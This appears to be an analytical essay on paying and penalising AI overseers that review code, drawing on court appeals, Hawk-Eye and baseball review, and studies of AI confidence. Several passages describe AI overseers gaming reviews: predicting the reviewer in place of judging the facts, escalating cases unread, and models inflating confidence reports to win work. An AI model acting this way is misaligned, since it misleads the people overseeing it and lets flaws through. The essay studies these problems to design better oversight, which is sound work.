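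Reversal can also create extra work for a court if the higher court sends the case back, though some courts seem able to pass that work on. *Delegation at the U.S. federal appellate courts* (Sarel and Demirtas, 2017) found that when the Supreme Court returned a case to an appeals court, the appeals court was more likely to send it on to the trial court. Similarly, if a company made an operator redo its overturned reviews instead of taking a deposit, the operator might hand the work to its cheapest model.

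### Contradicting others to look able

A judge's concern for reputation can make decisions worse. Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, models a judge who wants only to appear competent to whoever decides on promotions. Earlier decisions in similar cases point to one answer, which is right with probability q. The judge also forms a private view of the case, which is right with probability t. This t is the judge's ability, which only the judge knows, and it ranges from 50% for the weakest judges to 100% for the best.

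The judge then rules, and the losing side appeals if the chance of winning justifies the cost. The appeals court always finds the right answer. The person deciding on promotions sees the ruling but learns for certain whether it was right only if someone appeals.

Suppose earlier decisions are 95% reliable, and a judge with an ability of 80% privately disagrees with them. The chance that the judge is right and the earlier decisions are wrong is

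(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.04/0.23,

or about 17%. The judge should follow the earlier decisions. If there were no appeals, a judge who cared only about being right would contradict them only with an ability above 95%.

The career-minded judge in Levy's model contradicts earlier decisions even when they are reliable, and is then wrong 83% of the time. Such judges follow their own view whenever their ability exceeds a threshold, which never rises above 62.5%, however reliable the earlier decisions are. They do this because able judges have less need to rely on others' decisions, so contradicting those decisions signals ability. An able judge may even welcome an appeal, since a ruling that survives one confirms the judge's skill.

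Appeals discourage the weakest judges, those below the threshold, from contradicting earlier decisions, because doing so attracts more appeals and a reversal exposes the mistake. Levy also considers an evaluator who can find out the right answer in every case, whether or not anyone appeals. This makes decisions worse, because weak judges then face the same scrutiny whichever way they rule, and contradicting earlier decisions no longer brings an extra risk of exposure.

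This is a theoretical result, and it applies to overseers only if someone rewards them for looking clever. A monetary stake instead discourages contradicting earlier decisions. If both verdicts were equally likely to be reviewed and the reviewer was always right, the judge in the example would lose the stake on 83% of reviewed rulings by contradicting the earlier decisions, and on 17% by following them. But an operator selling code review might accept some lost stakes if customers were impressed by an overseer that found surprising flaws. The company could reduce this temptation by publishing how many of those flaws turned out to be real.

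### Leaving mistakes for the higher court

Judges who care more about justice than their careers may do worse for a different reason. In the model by Chopard and colleagues, appeals weaken these judges' motive to avoid errors when a reversal hurts them less than an uncorrected error. Appeals change how much an error hurts the judge by k(z − H), where k is the share of errors that appeals correct, z is how much a reversal hurts the judge, and H is how much an uncorrected error does. When z is smaller than H, a more reliable appeals court, which corrects a larger share of errors, weakens the motive further.

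Appeals can reduce final errors even when they make judges less careful, if they correct enough mistakes. Suppose a judge is wrong in 10% of cases when careful and 40% when careless, and becomes careless because appeals exist. If appeals correct more than 75% of mistakes and create no new ones, the final error rate is still below 10%. If they correct half, it is 20%. A company that randomly audits one verdict in ten and catches 90% of the errors in the verdicts it reviews would correct only 9% of all mistakes. If an overseer relied on those audits and became as careless as this judge, more than 36% of the final decisions would be wrong.

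In criminal cases, appeals also affect how potential offenders behave. Correcting errors makes punishment a better deterrent, so judges see fewer guilty defendants and have less reason to guard against wrongful acquittals. The published version of the paper, by Chopard, Fain and Roussey (2017), lists conditions under which appeals can do harm, including a judge who cares more about errors than reputation and a population in which few potential offenders gain much from crime. So the model doesn't predict that appeals generally make courts less accurate.

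It also rests on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that only people whom the first court wronged appeal, so no appeal overturns a correct decision. The second is that the appeals court corrects mistakes equally well whether or not the first judge worked hard.

### Paying for accuracy in the laboratory

A careful first judge may leave a fuller record that helps the appeals court get the case right. In *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, Feess and Sarel (2015) showed that a judge who cares about outcomes has no reason to work less because of appeals if the chance of an appeal is fixed and the judge's effort improves the appeals court's accuracy at least as much as the judge's own. Such a judge works harder the more they care about the outcome.

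About 150 students took part in an experiment designed to test this. Each started with 1,200 units, worth €2.40, and played either a judge or a potential thief. The potential thief could take another 1,200 units that would otherwise go to charity. If punished, they would lose everything except a small attendance fee. The judge could spend 400 units to raise the chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 70%. A computer then produced the verdict and decided any appeal. Judges earned nothing for a correct verdict, so those who paid for accuracy presumably cared about it.

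Each judge made this choice without appeals, with appeals, and with appeals plus a fine of 500 units for being reversed. When appeals were possible, half of all cases went to one. For some judges, the appeal was always 70% accurate. For the others, its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% if the judge had paid. The effect on the final verdict works out as follows:

| Condition | Correct if the judge doesn't pay | Correct if the judge pays | Gain |
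|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Appeal always 70% accurate | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Appeal more accurate if the judge pays | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

A judge who cares only about the outcome gains half as much for the same 400 units when the appeal is always 70% accurate. When effort also helps the appeal, the judge gets the full gain.

*Judicial Effort and the Appeals System* (Feess and Sarel, 2018) reports that effort rose when reversal carried a loss, when effort made the appeal more accurate, and when participants cared more about other people. These results suggest that decision-makers respond both to the threat of a penalty and to how much their work contributes to the final outcome.

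The first result is more interesting because the fine in the original design was too small to make paying for accuracy worthwhile on average. Paying 400 units for accuracy lowers the chance of reversal from 25% to 21% when the appeal's accuracy is fixed, which saves the judge only 20 units on average. When the judge's effort also improves the appeal, the chance falls to 17% and the saving is 40 units. By the formula for the minimum stake, the fine would have to be 10,000 units in the first case and 5,000 in the second. If the final experiment kept these payments, the fine can't have changed behaviour through expected earnings alone, except among judges who were already close to paying. Some participants may have disliked being reversed, or feared the fine more than its average cost justified.

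A model trained to maximise its average reward may not have any such dislike, so a small penalty may not work as well on it. The experiment also measured the students' willingness to pay for accuracy. They didn't read evidence or decide cases, so it can't show whether people facing a fine would notice more in a long file.

### From judges to AI overseers

Courts are probably a weak test of what a stake can do, because federal judges have life tenure. A judge whom higher courts often reverse keeps the same job and salary, whereas a company can stop using an AI overseer as soon as the overseer's record looks bad. So the small effects in the American studies don't show that a larger and more certain loss would fail. But judges also have years of legal training and professional norms, and Klein and Hume suspect that these, more than the risk of reversal, lead judges to follow higher courts. An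 overseer without comparable training would depend more on the stake.

Reputation also works differently, because a judge has one reputation for a whole career, while an operator can replace the model behind an overseer overnight. The company would have to keep separate records for the operator and for each model version, or a worse model could still be trusted because of an earlier model's good record.

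AI overseers could also come to rely on later correction, even if they have no concern for justice, because training can give them little reason to take care when a reviewer will fix their mistakes. Suppose a developer gives an overseer 1 point whenever the final decision is right, and a reviewer checks every verdict and corrects 90% of the wrong ones without spoiling any right ones. If care raises the overseer's accuracy from 60% to 90%, it would earn an average of 0.3 more points per verdict without review, but only 0.03 more with it. The developer can restore the full difference by scoring the overseer's own verdict instead of the final decision.

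Feess and Sarel's result bears on what the reviewer should see. They note that appeals courts in common-law countries such as the United States rely on facts gathered at trial, while those in civil-law countries reconsider cases fully. A company could likewise give the reviewer the overseer's test results and notes, which would make the overseer's careful work more useful to the final decision. But a reviewer who starts from the overseer's notes may also repeat its mistakes. As a compromise, the reviewer could record a verdict before reading the notes, then decide whether to change it.

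The biggest difference from AI oversight is that appeals courts mainly settle what the law means, whereas the overseer in the password example is judging a fact. Lower courts have to follow the higher court's answer, so predicting it is a large part of a lower judge's job, and a judge who does it well is in one sense getting the law right. But the old session stays active after the password reset whatever the reviewer thinks, so an overseer that became very good at predicting its reviewer could keep its stake and still let the intruder in. Attaint is a closer parallel because it dealt with mistakes of fact, but the larger jury couldn't test the facts directly, as a reviewer can by running the code.

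## Risk aversion and defensive verdicts

The stakes and fees worked out so far assume an overseer that cares only about its average loss. Most people and small firms also dislike uncertainty, and would give up some money to avoid a rare, large loss. This risk aversion raises the fee a company must pay. It can also produce defensive verdicts, which an overseer gives to protect itself rather than because the evidence favours them.

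### The price of a rare, large loss

Economists often describe risk aversion with logarithmic utility, under which losing half of one's money hurts equally whether one started with $100 or $1 million. Suppose an overseer with wealth W has a probability π of losing a stake D. The certain loss that would feel just as bad is

W − W(1 − D/W)^π.

In the running example, a careful overseer has a 1.8% chance of losing $41.67 when the company reviews one verdict in ten. If the company reviews every verdict, the stake falls to $4.17 and the chance of losing it rises to 18%. Both cost 75 cents on average, but they don't feel the same:

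| Overseer's wealth | 1.8% chance of losing $41.67 feels like | 18% chance of losing $4.17 feels like |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1.59 | $0.78 |
| $100 | $0.97 | $0.76 |
| $1,000 | $0.77 | $0.75 |

To hire the overseer who has $100, the company has to add about 21 cents to the $1.75 fee if it rarely reviews verdicts, and about 1 cent if it reviews all of them.

The same fear makes skimming less attractive, so the company can require a smaller stake. For this overseer, about $34.50 is enough to justify $1 of effort. The fee then falls back to about $1.76, but the company also collects less in forfeits. Its net cost is about $1.14 per verdict, compared with $1 for a risk-neutral overseer.

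An operator that gives many verdicts has less reason to fear forfeits. If it gives 10,000 careful verdicts a day and its errors are unrelated, it will lose about $7,500 a day in stakes, and on most days the loss will be within $1,100 of that, so it can treat the forfeits as a running cost. But an AI overseer can make the same mistake repeatedly. If one misunderstanding spoils 1,000 verdicts, the reviewer will overturn about 90 of them, and the operator will lose an extra $3,750 at once.

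### When fear changes the verdict

Risk aversion affects the choice between accepting and rejecting only when the two possible losses differ in size. If both verdicts carry the same stake, the overseer chooses the one it is less likely to lose on, however risk-averse it is. One-sided appeals bias that choice even for a risk-neutral overseer, which is where the 83% threshold for rejecting came from.

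Risk-neutral and risk-averse overseers behave differently under one of the remedies for one-sided appeals, a larger stake on acceptances. Suppose half of wrong rejections go to review with $10 at stake, a tenth of wrong acceptances go to review with $50 at stake, and the reviewer never errs. A wrong verdict costs $5 on average either way, so a risk-neutral overseer rejects any change that is more than 50% likely to be bad. For an overseer with $100 and logarithmic utility, losing $50 is 6.6 times as bad as losing $10, though it is only five times as much money. This overseer rejects any change that is more than 43% likely to be bad, including some that it thinks are probably sound. Cutting the stake on acceptances to about $41 would bring the threshold back to 50%, but that figure depends on the overseer's wealth, which the company may not know.

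### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

Professional tennis is a rare setting for studying how people judge when they can be overruled, because a camera system called Hawk-Eye records the right answer. It reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras, with an average error of 3.6 mm. Before 2006, Hawk-Eye recorded matches for broadcasters but had no effect on the calls. That year, tournaments began to let players challenge line calls, and the umpire's call could be overturned based on Hawk-Eye's reading.

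Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, compared 109 men's singles matches without review and 589 with it, from 2005 to 2008. Hawk-Eye's records show where each ball bounced but not what the umpire called, so they inferred the calls from what happened next. If a ball landed out and the players went on for at least three more strokes, for example, the umpire must have treated it as in. To recover the calls that Hawk-Eye had reversed, they matched records of players' challenges to points. In a check against video of 43 matches, 4.9% of the challenges had been matched to the wrong point. They compared umpires' mistake rates for balls at the same distance from the line, allowing for the ball's speed, the score, the round and the level of the tournament.

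Umpires seem to have become slightly more accurate. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the mistake rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 8%, though the margin of error includes no change. The shift towards calling balls in is clearer. Umpires called 49.0% of balls within 20 mm of the line in, up from 42.8%. The mistake rate rose by 8.5 percentage points from 25.0% for balls that landed just out, and fell for balls that landed just in.

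The raw figures for all balls within 100 mm show both the umpires' response and the machine's corrections:

| Per 100 close calls | Called in but landed out | Called out but landed in |
|---|---|---|
| Umpire's mistakes without review | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| Umpire's mistakes with review | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| Mistakes that a challenge corrected | 2.09 | 1.35 |
| Mistakes that remained | 4.10 | 4.92 |

Total mistakes fell from 13.89 to 12.46 before any correction, and to 9.02 after it. Umpires had previously been biased towards calling close balls out, so part of the shift may only have offset that bias.

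Umpires generally improved, but on serves within 20 mm of the line their mistake rate rose by 7.3 points from 31.9%. On other shots that close, it fell by about 3 points, which could be chance. One possible explanation, from Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024), is that umpires already watched serves as closely as they could, so the threat of review couldn't make them see better and only changed what they called when unsure.

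Umpires probably favour "in" because a mistaken "in" call is easier to correct than a mistaken "out" call. A call of "out" stops the point. If Hawk-Eye then shows that the ball was in, the players cannot resume the rally, and the umpire has to decide in front of the crowd whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger.

The chance of being reversed would instead have pushed umpires towards "out", because challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls and only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. An umpire who cared only about avoiding reversals, and minded them all equally, would have called a ball in only when more than 61% sure. An umpire who cared only about reversals would lean towards "in" only if having an "out" call reversed hurt more than 1.6 times as much as having an "in" call reversed. So a company that equalises its review rates can still get defensive verdicts if one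 kind of reversal is more unpleasant than the other.

In a 2025 version of the paper, Almog and colleagues tried to measure this unpleasantness. Their model assumes that umpires weigh the effort of paying attention against the penalty for mistakes. They used umpires' accuracy before review to estimate how much effort attention took, then worked out what extra penalty would explain the calls umpires made afterwards. By this estimate, umpires cared 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. The figure depends on the model, and they left it out of the main text of the 2026 revision.

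The revision adds evidence from within matches. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, umpires called more of the later close balls in, and after it reversed an "in" call, they called fewer in. The first response was larger by 8.9 points per reversal. These umpires faced no fine, and the men's tour didn't use Hawk-Eye to assess them in those years.

Tournaments with review mostly came later than those without it, and the data don't identify individual umpires, so other changes could explain part of the shift. When Almog and colleagues compared only events that appeared in both periods, the rise in mistakes just outside the line, relative to those just inside, shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

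Whether such a shift does harm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the two kinds are equally bad, the umpires' response made review more valuable, because it left fewer mistakes than correction alone would have. But if a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, the response made review less valuable. Accepting insecure code could easily be that much worse than rejecting secure code.

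### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire judges whether the pitch passed through the strike zone (a strike) or missed it (a ball). The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and a camera system decides. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. Blum (2026) reports in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* that the cameras overturned 54% of challenged calls in the first season, and that catchers were far more successful than batters. Players choose which calls to challenge, so 54% isn't the umpires' overall error rate.

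*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) examined 4.1 million calls by 141 umpires from 2015 to August 2026. For each season, the researchers estimated where umpires drew the edge of the strike zone and how sharply their calls changed from ball to strike at that edge. This distinguishes an umpire who sees better, and so makes sharper calls, from one who only becomes more cautious and moves the edge.

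In 2026, the edge of the strike zone that umpires called moved inwards, towards the automated zone, by more than expected from the trend of earlier seasons, while the sharpness of their calls stayed on its existing trend. As a result, wrongly called strikes fell, but wrongly called balls mostly did not. For the most common type of fastball, umpires called strikes on 25.0% of pitches just outside the automated zone, compared with an average of 41.9% in 2015–2025. They called balls on 15.4% of pitches just inside it, compared with 15.3%. For changeups, a slower pitch, these wrongly called balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

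The league also changed the official definition of the strike zone in 2026. Lee and colleagues adjusted for this, but they couldn't fully separate its effect from that of the challenges. Umpires before 2026 were not trying to match the automated zone, so some of the calls counted as errors followed the rules of the time.

Baseball looks less like defensive judging than tennis does. Both teams can challenge, and correcting a call usually only changes the count of balls and strikes. Umpires moved towards the reviewer's standard, which reduced total errors by about a quarter for most types of pitch. Before 2026, umpires had generally favoured batters with several All-Star selections by giving them a smaller strike zone, but this advantage also shrank.

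After the cameras reversed a single call from ball to strike, the umpire's strike zone widened at that edge for the rest of the game. By the start of the umpire's next game, Lee and colleagues could no longer detect any change, though they can't rule out a small one.

### Asking the higher court first

A decision-maker with more time than an umpire can protect itself by finding out what the reviewer thinks before deciding. In China, a lower court can do this through *qingshi*, asking a higher court for an advisory opinion on a pending case.

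Chinese judges have reason to want this protection. The legal scholar Carl Minzner describes court responsibility systems that discipline judges for incorrectly decided cases (*cuo'an*), and traces their main elements to imperial China. He argues that punishing judges for legal error has created serious practical problems. More recent reforms kept judges personally responsible. *How Judicial Discipline Works in China?* (China Justice Observer, 2018) describes opinions that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2015, as part of a reform meant to hold judges accountable for life for the cases they handle.

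Chinese judges are supposed to ask a higher court for an advisory opinion only to clarify a point of law. *Use of Advisory Opinions By the Judiciary Draws Media Fire* (CECC, 2005), from the US congressional commission on China, reports that they also ask to avoid responsibility for cases involving powerful government agencies. They risk discipline from the higher court if they give in to an agency and the anger of officials if they resist. Fear of punishment for error is therefore only part of the explanation, and the practice might be rarer in courts without that political pressure.

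Asking first also takes time. Du and Yu, who write about Chinese law, note that most of the cases are major or difficult, and that higher courts usually take a long time to reply and may pass the question up as far as the Supreme People's Court.

The bigger problem for a staking scheme is that asking first makes the later review less than independent. If the losing party appeals, the higher court reviews a decision that follows its own advice. Suppose an AI overseer could ask the reviewer about the password change before giving its verdict. If the reviewer missed the flaw and advised accepting, an audit by the same reviewer would uphold the acceptance and return the stake. Asking first would also distort the company's records. In the running example, reviews overturn 18% of a careful overseer's verdicts. If the overseer asked first in a random half of its cases and always followed the answer,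 that figure would fall to 9%, even if its own judgment hadn't improved.

Committees can spread responsibility in a similar way. In Chinese courts, an adjudication committee of senior judges can tell the judge how to decide a major case. *Black Hole of Responsibility*, a study of the committee in one court, found that it offered little help with difficult civil cases and had become a way for both judges and committee members to avoid responsibility. China Justice Observer describes a rule that could counter this by holding members liable if they voted with the majority and their order leads to a wrong judgment. That gives each member a reason to read the case, but it may also lead the committee to choose the safest answer.

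### Whether AI models act as if risk-averse

A developer who trains an AI overseer to maximise its average reward is training it to be risk-neutral. A risk-neutral overseer would treat a 1.8% chance of losing 41.67 points the same as an 18% chance of losing 4.17 points. Rare penalties are still worse for training because they give a noisier signal. Measuring the difference between careful and careless judging to the same precision takes about 15 times as many verdicts and about 1.5 times as many reviews with the rare penalty.

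A trained model that refuses to answer isn't necessarily risk-averse either. When Mohamadi and colleagues' small model declined every logic puzzle under a 20-point penalty, answering would have raised its average score only if it was more than 95% sure. If it was never that sure, declining every puzzle gave it the best average score. The same reasoning could explain why the solver that Agarwal and colleagues trained abstained so often.

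In the earlier experiments with penalties stated in a prompt, models showed no consistent attitude to risk. Some frontier models almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty was heavy, while GPT-4o looked far too cautious. The extra effort that Nahum and colleagues saw under threat of a loss resembles human loss aversion, but it doesn't show which verdict a model would choose.

Abstention tests also can't separate a model's attitude to risk from its confidence. A model that answers despite a heavy penalty may be tolerant of risk or overconfident. A cleaner test would state the probabilities. An operator could tell the model that it has $100 and offer to remove each of the two gambles in the running example for 85 cents. A risk-neutral model would refuse both offers, because each gamble costs only 75 cents on average. A model with logarithmic utility would pay to avoid the rare,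 large loss but not the frequent, small one. Even then, its answers might not predict how it behaves when reviewing code.

When the stake is money, the operator's attitude to risk may matter more than the model's. A small firm that fears losing its deposit can instruct a risk-neutral model to reject doubtful cases, or train it with an extra penalty for mistaken acceptances. The model's verdicts would then be as defensive as a risk-averse person's.

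### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to make stakes smaller and reviews more frequent. In the running example, reviewing every verdict instead of one in ten lowers the fee by about 20 cents for an overseer with $100. But this takes nine extra reviews for every ten verdicts, so it saves money only if a review costs less than about 22 cents. A careful review costs the overseer $1, so an equally careful reviewer would probably be too expensive. Hiring operators that can spread their losses over thousands of verdicts is cheaper, but it shuts out small operators.

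Equal penalties for both kinds of error remove one reason to prefer the safer verdict, provided both kinds are equally likely to be discovered. The tennis results suggest that the company should also consider consequences other than the stake. If a mistaken acceptance leads to an emergency withdrawal of the software and an angry meeting, while a mistaken rejection leads only to a quiet correction, a human overseer will lean towards rejecting even when the stakes are the same. The company could handle both kinds of reversal privately and in the same way. When one kind of error does much more harm, the company has to set unequal penalties and allow for the extra weight a risk-averse overseer gives to the larger one.

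A third remedy is to let the overseer pass a doubtful case to a specialist. Suppose the overseer has read a change and believes that its verdict has a probability c of being right. If it gives that verdict, it earns the $1.75 fee and loses on average

0.1 × $41.67 × (0.9 − 0.8c).

If passing a case to the specialist earns nothing, a risk-neutral overseer passes it on when less than 60% sure of its verdict. A risk-averse overseer with $100 and logarithmic utility passes it on when less than about 71% sure, so the specialist receives more cases.

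The company can adjust the threshold by paying the overseer to escalate. If a wrong verdict does $20 of harm, and a specialist who is always right charges $5, the company should want the overseer to escalate whenever it is less than 75% sure. Paying a risk-neutral overseer 50 cents per escalated case sets the threshold at that level.

However, the payment rewards an overseer for escalating every case unread. It would earn 50 cents per case that way, while a careful overseer that decides every case at the minimum fee only breaks even. The company could limit the share of cases an overseer may escalate, or plant some easy cases and charge it for escalating them. The limit would sometimes penalise an overseer that had an unusual run of hard cases, and the charge would sometimes penalise one that was honestly unsure about an easy case. The specialist must also be someone other than the reviewer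 who would hear an appeal, or escalation would be another way of asking the higher court first.

The last remedy is to penalise only carelessness. The reviewer would check whether the overseer ran the code and followed the required steps, and would return the stake if it had, even if its verdict was wrong. Suppose this check detects 80% of skimmed reviews and wrongly flags 1% of careful ones. If one verdict in ten is checked, a stake of about $12.70 makes careful review more profitable than skimming. A careful overseer loses an average of just over 1 cent per verdict, so the minimum fee falls from $1.75 to about $1.01. The overseer then faces almost no risk that would make its verdicts defensive.

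In return, the company has to say in advance what careful work consists of. It can do this exactly when the task is to run a specified model on a specified input, but not when the task is to find a flaw that nobody has thought of. An overseer might then complete every step on the company's list without thinking about what the change does. If the list for the password change didn't include trying an old session after a reset, the overseer could follow every instruction, accept the change and keep its stake. The company would also have to pay for ordinary reviews to find out what its list had left out.

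## Overconfident overseers

An overseer decides how carefully to work by weighing the effort against the loss it expects. It has to estimate how likely a reviewer is to overturn its verdict, and an overseer that trusts its quick impressions too much will underestimate that likelihood.

In the running example, careful verdicts are right 90% of the time and careless ones 60%, so a stake of $41.67 makes care worthwhile. Suppose the overseer believes that its careless verdicts are right 85% of the time. Care then seems to add only 5 percentage points, and the stake has to reach

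$1/(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05) = $250

before the effort seems worth $1. Overconfidence raises the stake only if it shrinks the perceived benefit of care:

| Believed accuracy when careful | Believed accuracy when careless | Stake that makes care seem worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (true) | 60% (true) | $41.67 |
| 90% | 75% | $83.33 |
| 90% | 85% | $250.00 |
| 98% | 68% | $41.67 |
| 98% | 60% | $32.89 |

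If an overseer overrates its careful and careless work equally, it responds to the stake as it would if it judged its work accurately, though it may accept too low a fee. An overseer that overrates only its careful work needs a smaller stake than usual.

The company could demand a $250 stake from everyone. A careful overseer would then lose $4.50 per verdict on average, so the fee would have to rise to $5.50. The company would recover the increase through forfeits, but operators would have six times as much money locked up. Risk-averse operators would also want more pay. An overseer with $1,000 and logarithmic utility would need about 66 cents more per verdict.

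### When confidence buys influence

At the minimum stake and fee, losses don't drive overconfident overseers out. An overseer that trusts its 85% confidence expects to earn 83 cents per verdict by skimming, but it breaks even, just as a careful overseer does. With a $60 stake and the matching $2.08 fee, skimming loses 44 cents per verdict. An operator with $1,000 would then run out of money after about 2,300 verdicts, about 900 of them wrong.

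If overseers instead choose their own stakes and the company weights their votes in proportion, an overconfident overseer can get more influence than an equally accurate one that knows its accuracy. Suppose two overseers have $100 each and are both right 60% of the time. On each reviewed vote, they win the amount they staked if they are right and lose it if they are wrong. An overseer with logarithmic utility that believes it has a probability c of being right stakes a share 2c − 1 of its money. The overseer that knows its accuracy therefore stakes $20, while the one that believes it is right 85% of the time stakes $70, so its vote counts for 3.5 times as much.

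On a typical run, the overconfident overseer's money shrinks by about 15% per reviewed vote, while the other's grows by 2%. Their stakes become equal after about seven reviews, or 70 votes if the company reviews one in ten. This happens fairly quickly only because the overconfident overseer bets recklessly. If both stake a tenth as much, $7 and $2, the overconfident overseer's money grows faster than the other's, because anyone who is right 60% of the time wins even-money bets on average. An overseer with that accuracy typically loses money over time only if it stakes more than about 39% of its money each time. The company could pay winners less than they staked, or cap stakes. A cap of 20% of an overseer's money would give these two equal votes.

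Systems that combine several AI models can give more influence to confident models without requiring them to stake anything. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) analyses a rule under which an agent's weight grows exponentially with its confidence. At one illustrative setting, an agent with a confidence of 0.85 gets 12 times the weight of one at 0.60. The rule works if more confident agents are less likely to be wrong. However, *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) cites evidence that models' confidence can be inversely related to their accuracy on hard tasks.

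### How well AI reviewers judge their own verdicts

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest measurement to the password example. Three models attempted 100 difficult software tasks, and a second agent built on the same model then read each patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. In another version, the reviewer was instructed to look for bugs before estimating. Hidden tests determined which patches worked.

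| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate, ordinary review | Average estimate, bug hunt | Ranks a good patch above a bad one: ordinary review | Same, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 55% | 64% |

The last two columns show how often the reviewer gave a working patch a higher estimate than a failing one, where guessing would score 50%. The reviewers were much too confident, and their estimates were of little use for identifying bad patches. All three models are now much weaker than the best current models, and with 100 tasks the margins of error are wide, especially for the ranking.

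A stake based on the Brier score would have penalized these reviewers heavily. With a maximum loss of $100, the ordinary GPT reviewer would have lost about $40 per reviewed verdict. An overseer that said 35% every time, without opening the code, would have lost about $23. It would also have been perfectly calibrated, because calibration only requires that statements made with 35% confidence come true 35% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any constant forecast that equals the average success rate. So a company also has to check whether an overseer is more confident in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones.

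The bug hunt cost 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review. For GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, so a simple statistical correction to the ordinary estimates would have improved calibration for less money. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered the estimates for bad patches more than those for good ones, which suggests that the reviewers found real problems, though neither difference was statistically significant. In one case, the ordinary reviewer was 85% sure that a one-line fix was correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field, and put the probability at 25%.

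GPT and Gemini were both overconfident in every pairing, and both gave higher estimates to GPT's patches than to Gemini's. A model's preference for its own work therefore doesn't explain the results.

### Betting on a debate

An overseer that appeals or challenges a verdict has to estimate whether it will win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models make a similar estimate in 60 three-round debates on policy questions. After every speech, both debaters privately bet between 0 and 100 on their own victory, and they were told to think of the bets as dollars.

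Only one side can win a debate, so the average bet should be 50. It was 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the last ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with bets above 75. This comparison does not depend on knowing who won, which is useful because the AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen tried often disagreed with one another and with themselves.

The average bet rose even when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1 to 75.2, so unequal opponents can't explain the rise either. When the prompt also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet still rose from 50.0 to 57.1. Asking them to consider why the opponent might win limited the rise to about 3 points, from 67.0 to 70.1.

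College debaters in an earlier study put their chances of winning at about 65%, so people are overconfident too, although their answers varied much more. Prasad and Nguyen mention no payoff that depended on the bets, so the experiment measures what models say about their chances, not how they respond to losses. The models tested, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old.

Errors of this size would be expensive in a bonded challenge. With the earlier $25 reward and $75 bond, a challenger that is 83% sure expects to gain about $8. If it is right only 50% of the time, it loses $25 on average.

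Models sometimes report more confidence than they have. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studied how AI agents signal confidence to people who might delegate work to them. An agent that was told its true probability of success still reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks where that probability was low. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that agents inflated their confidence when their reports determined how work was allocated. Under scoring rules designed to reward honesty, they inflated it much less once they had help working out their payoffs. An operator that wants honest confidence reports should therefore calculate the payoffs for the model, as with the abstention thresholds earlier, but this won't correct a model that is wrong about its own accuracy.

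### People who check AI answers

Checking an answer can make human overseers more confident, even when the answer is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants estimated how likely each answer was, saw GPT-4's answer and gave new estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

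Research raised participants' confidence in the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, though by less when it was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer, but they were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts later judged that only 39% of the questions suggested for wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

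Always accepting GPT-4's answer would have been right 75% of the time, so 20 minutes of work did not improve accuracy. In the formula for the minimum stake, careful accuracy was no higher than careless accuracy, so no stake could have made the research worthwhile. This result applies to non-experts with limited time. A surgeon might become much more accurate after 20 minutes on a surgical question, and a stake could then be useful.

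An earlier experiment with 192 people used GPT-3.5, which was also right 75% of the time on its own. People who questioned it freely before answering were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who first read its arguments for both answers. According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the research, reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. But their stated probabilities scored worse overall, with an average Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329.

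These results contrast with a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On factual questions, conversations that led to right answers averaged 4.5 human messages and those that led to wrong answers 5.6, and people did best when they sent no messages. The reanalysis found no such pattern on questions about long stories that participants had no time to read. On the factual questions, participants may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Hard questions may also have produced both longer conversations and more errors. If deference explains the gains, they will fade as models come to know everything their overseers know.

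In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents working on software. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often didn't run the test that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though the share of defects they found varied widely. Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

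### More effort now, better estimates later

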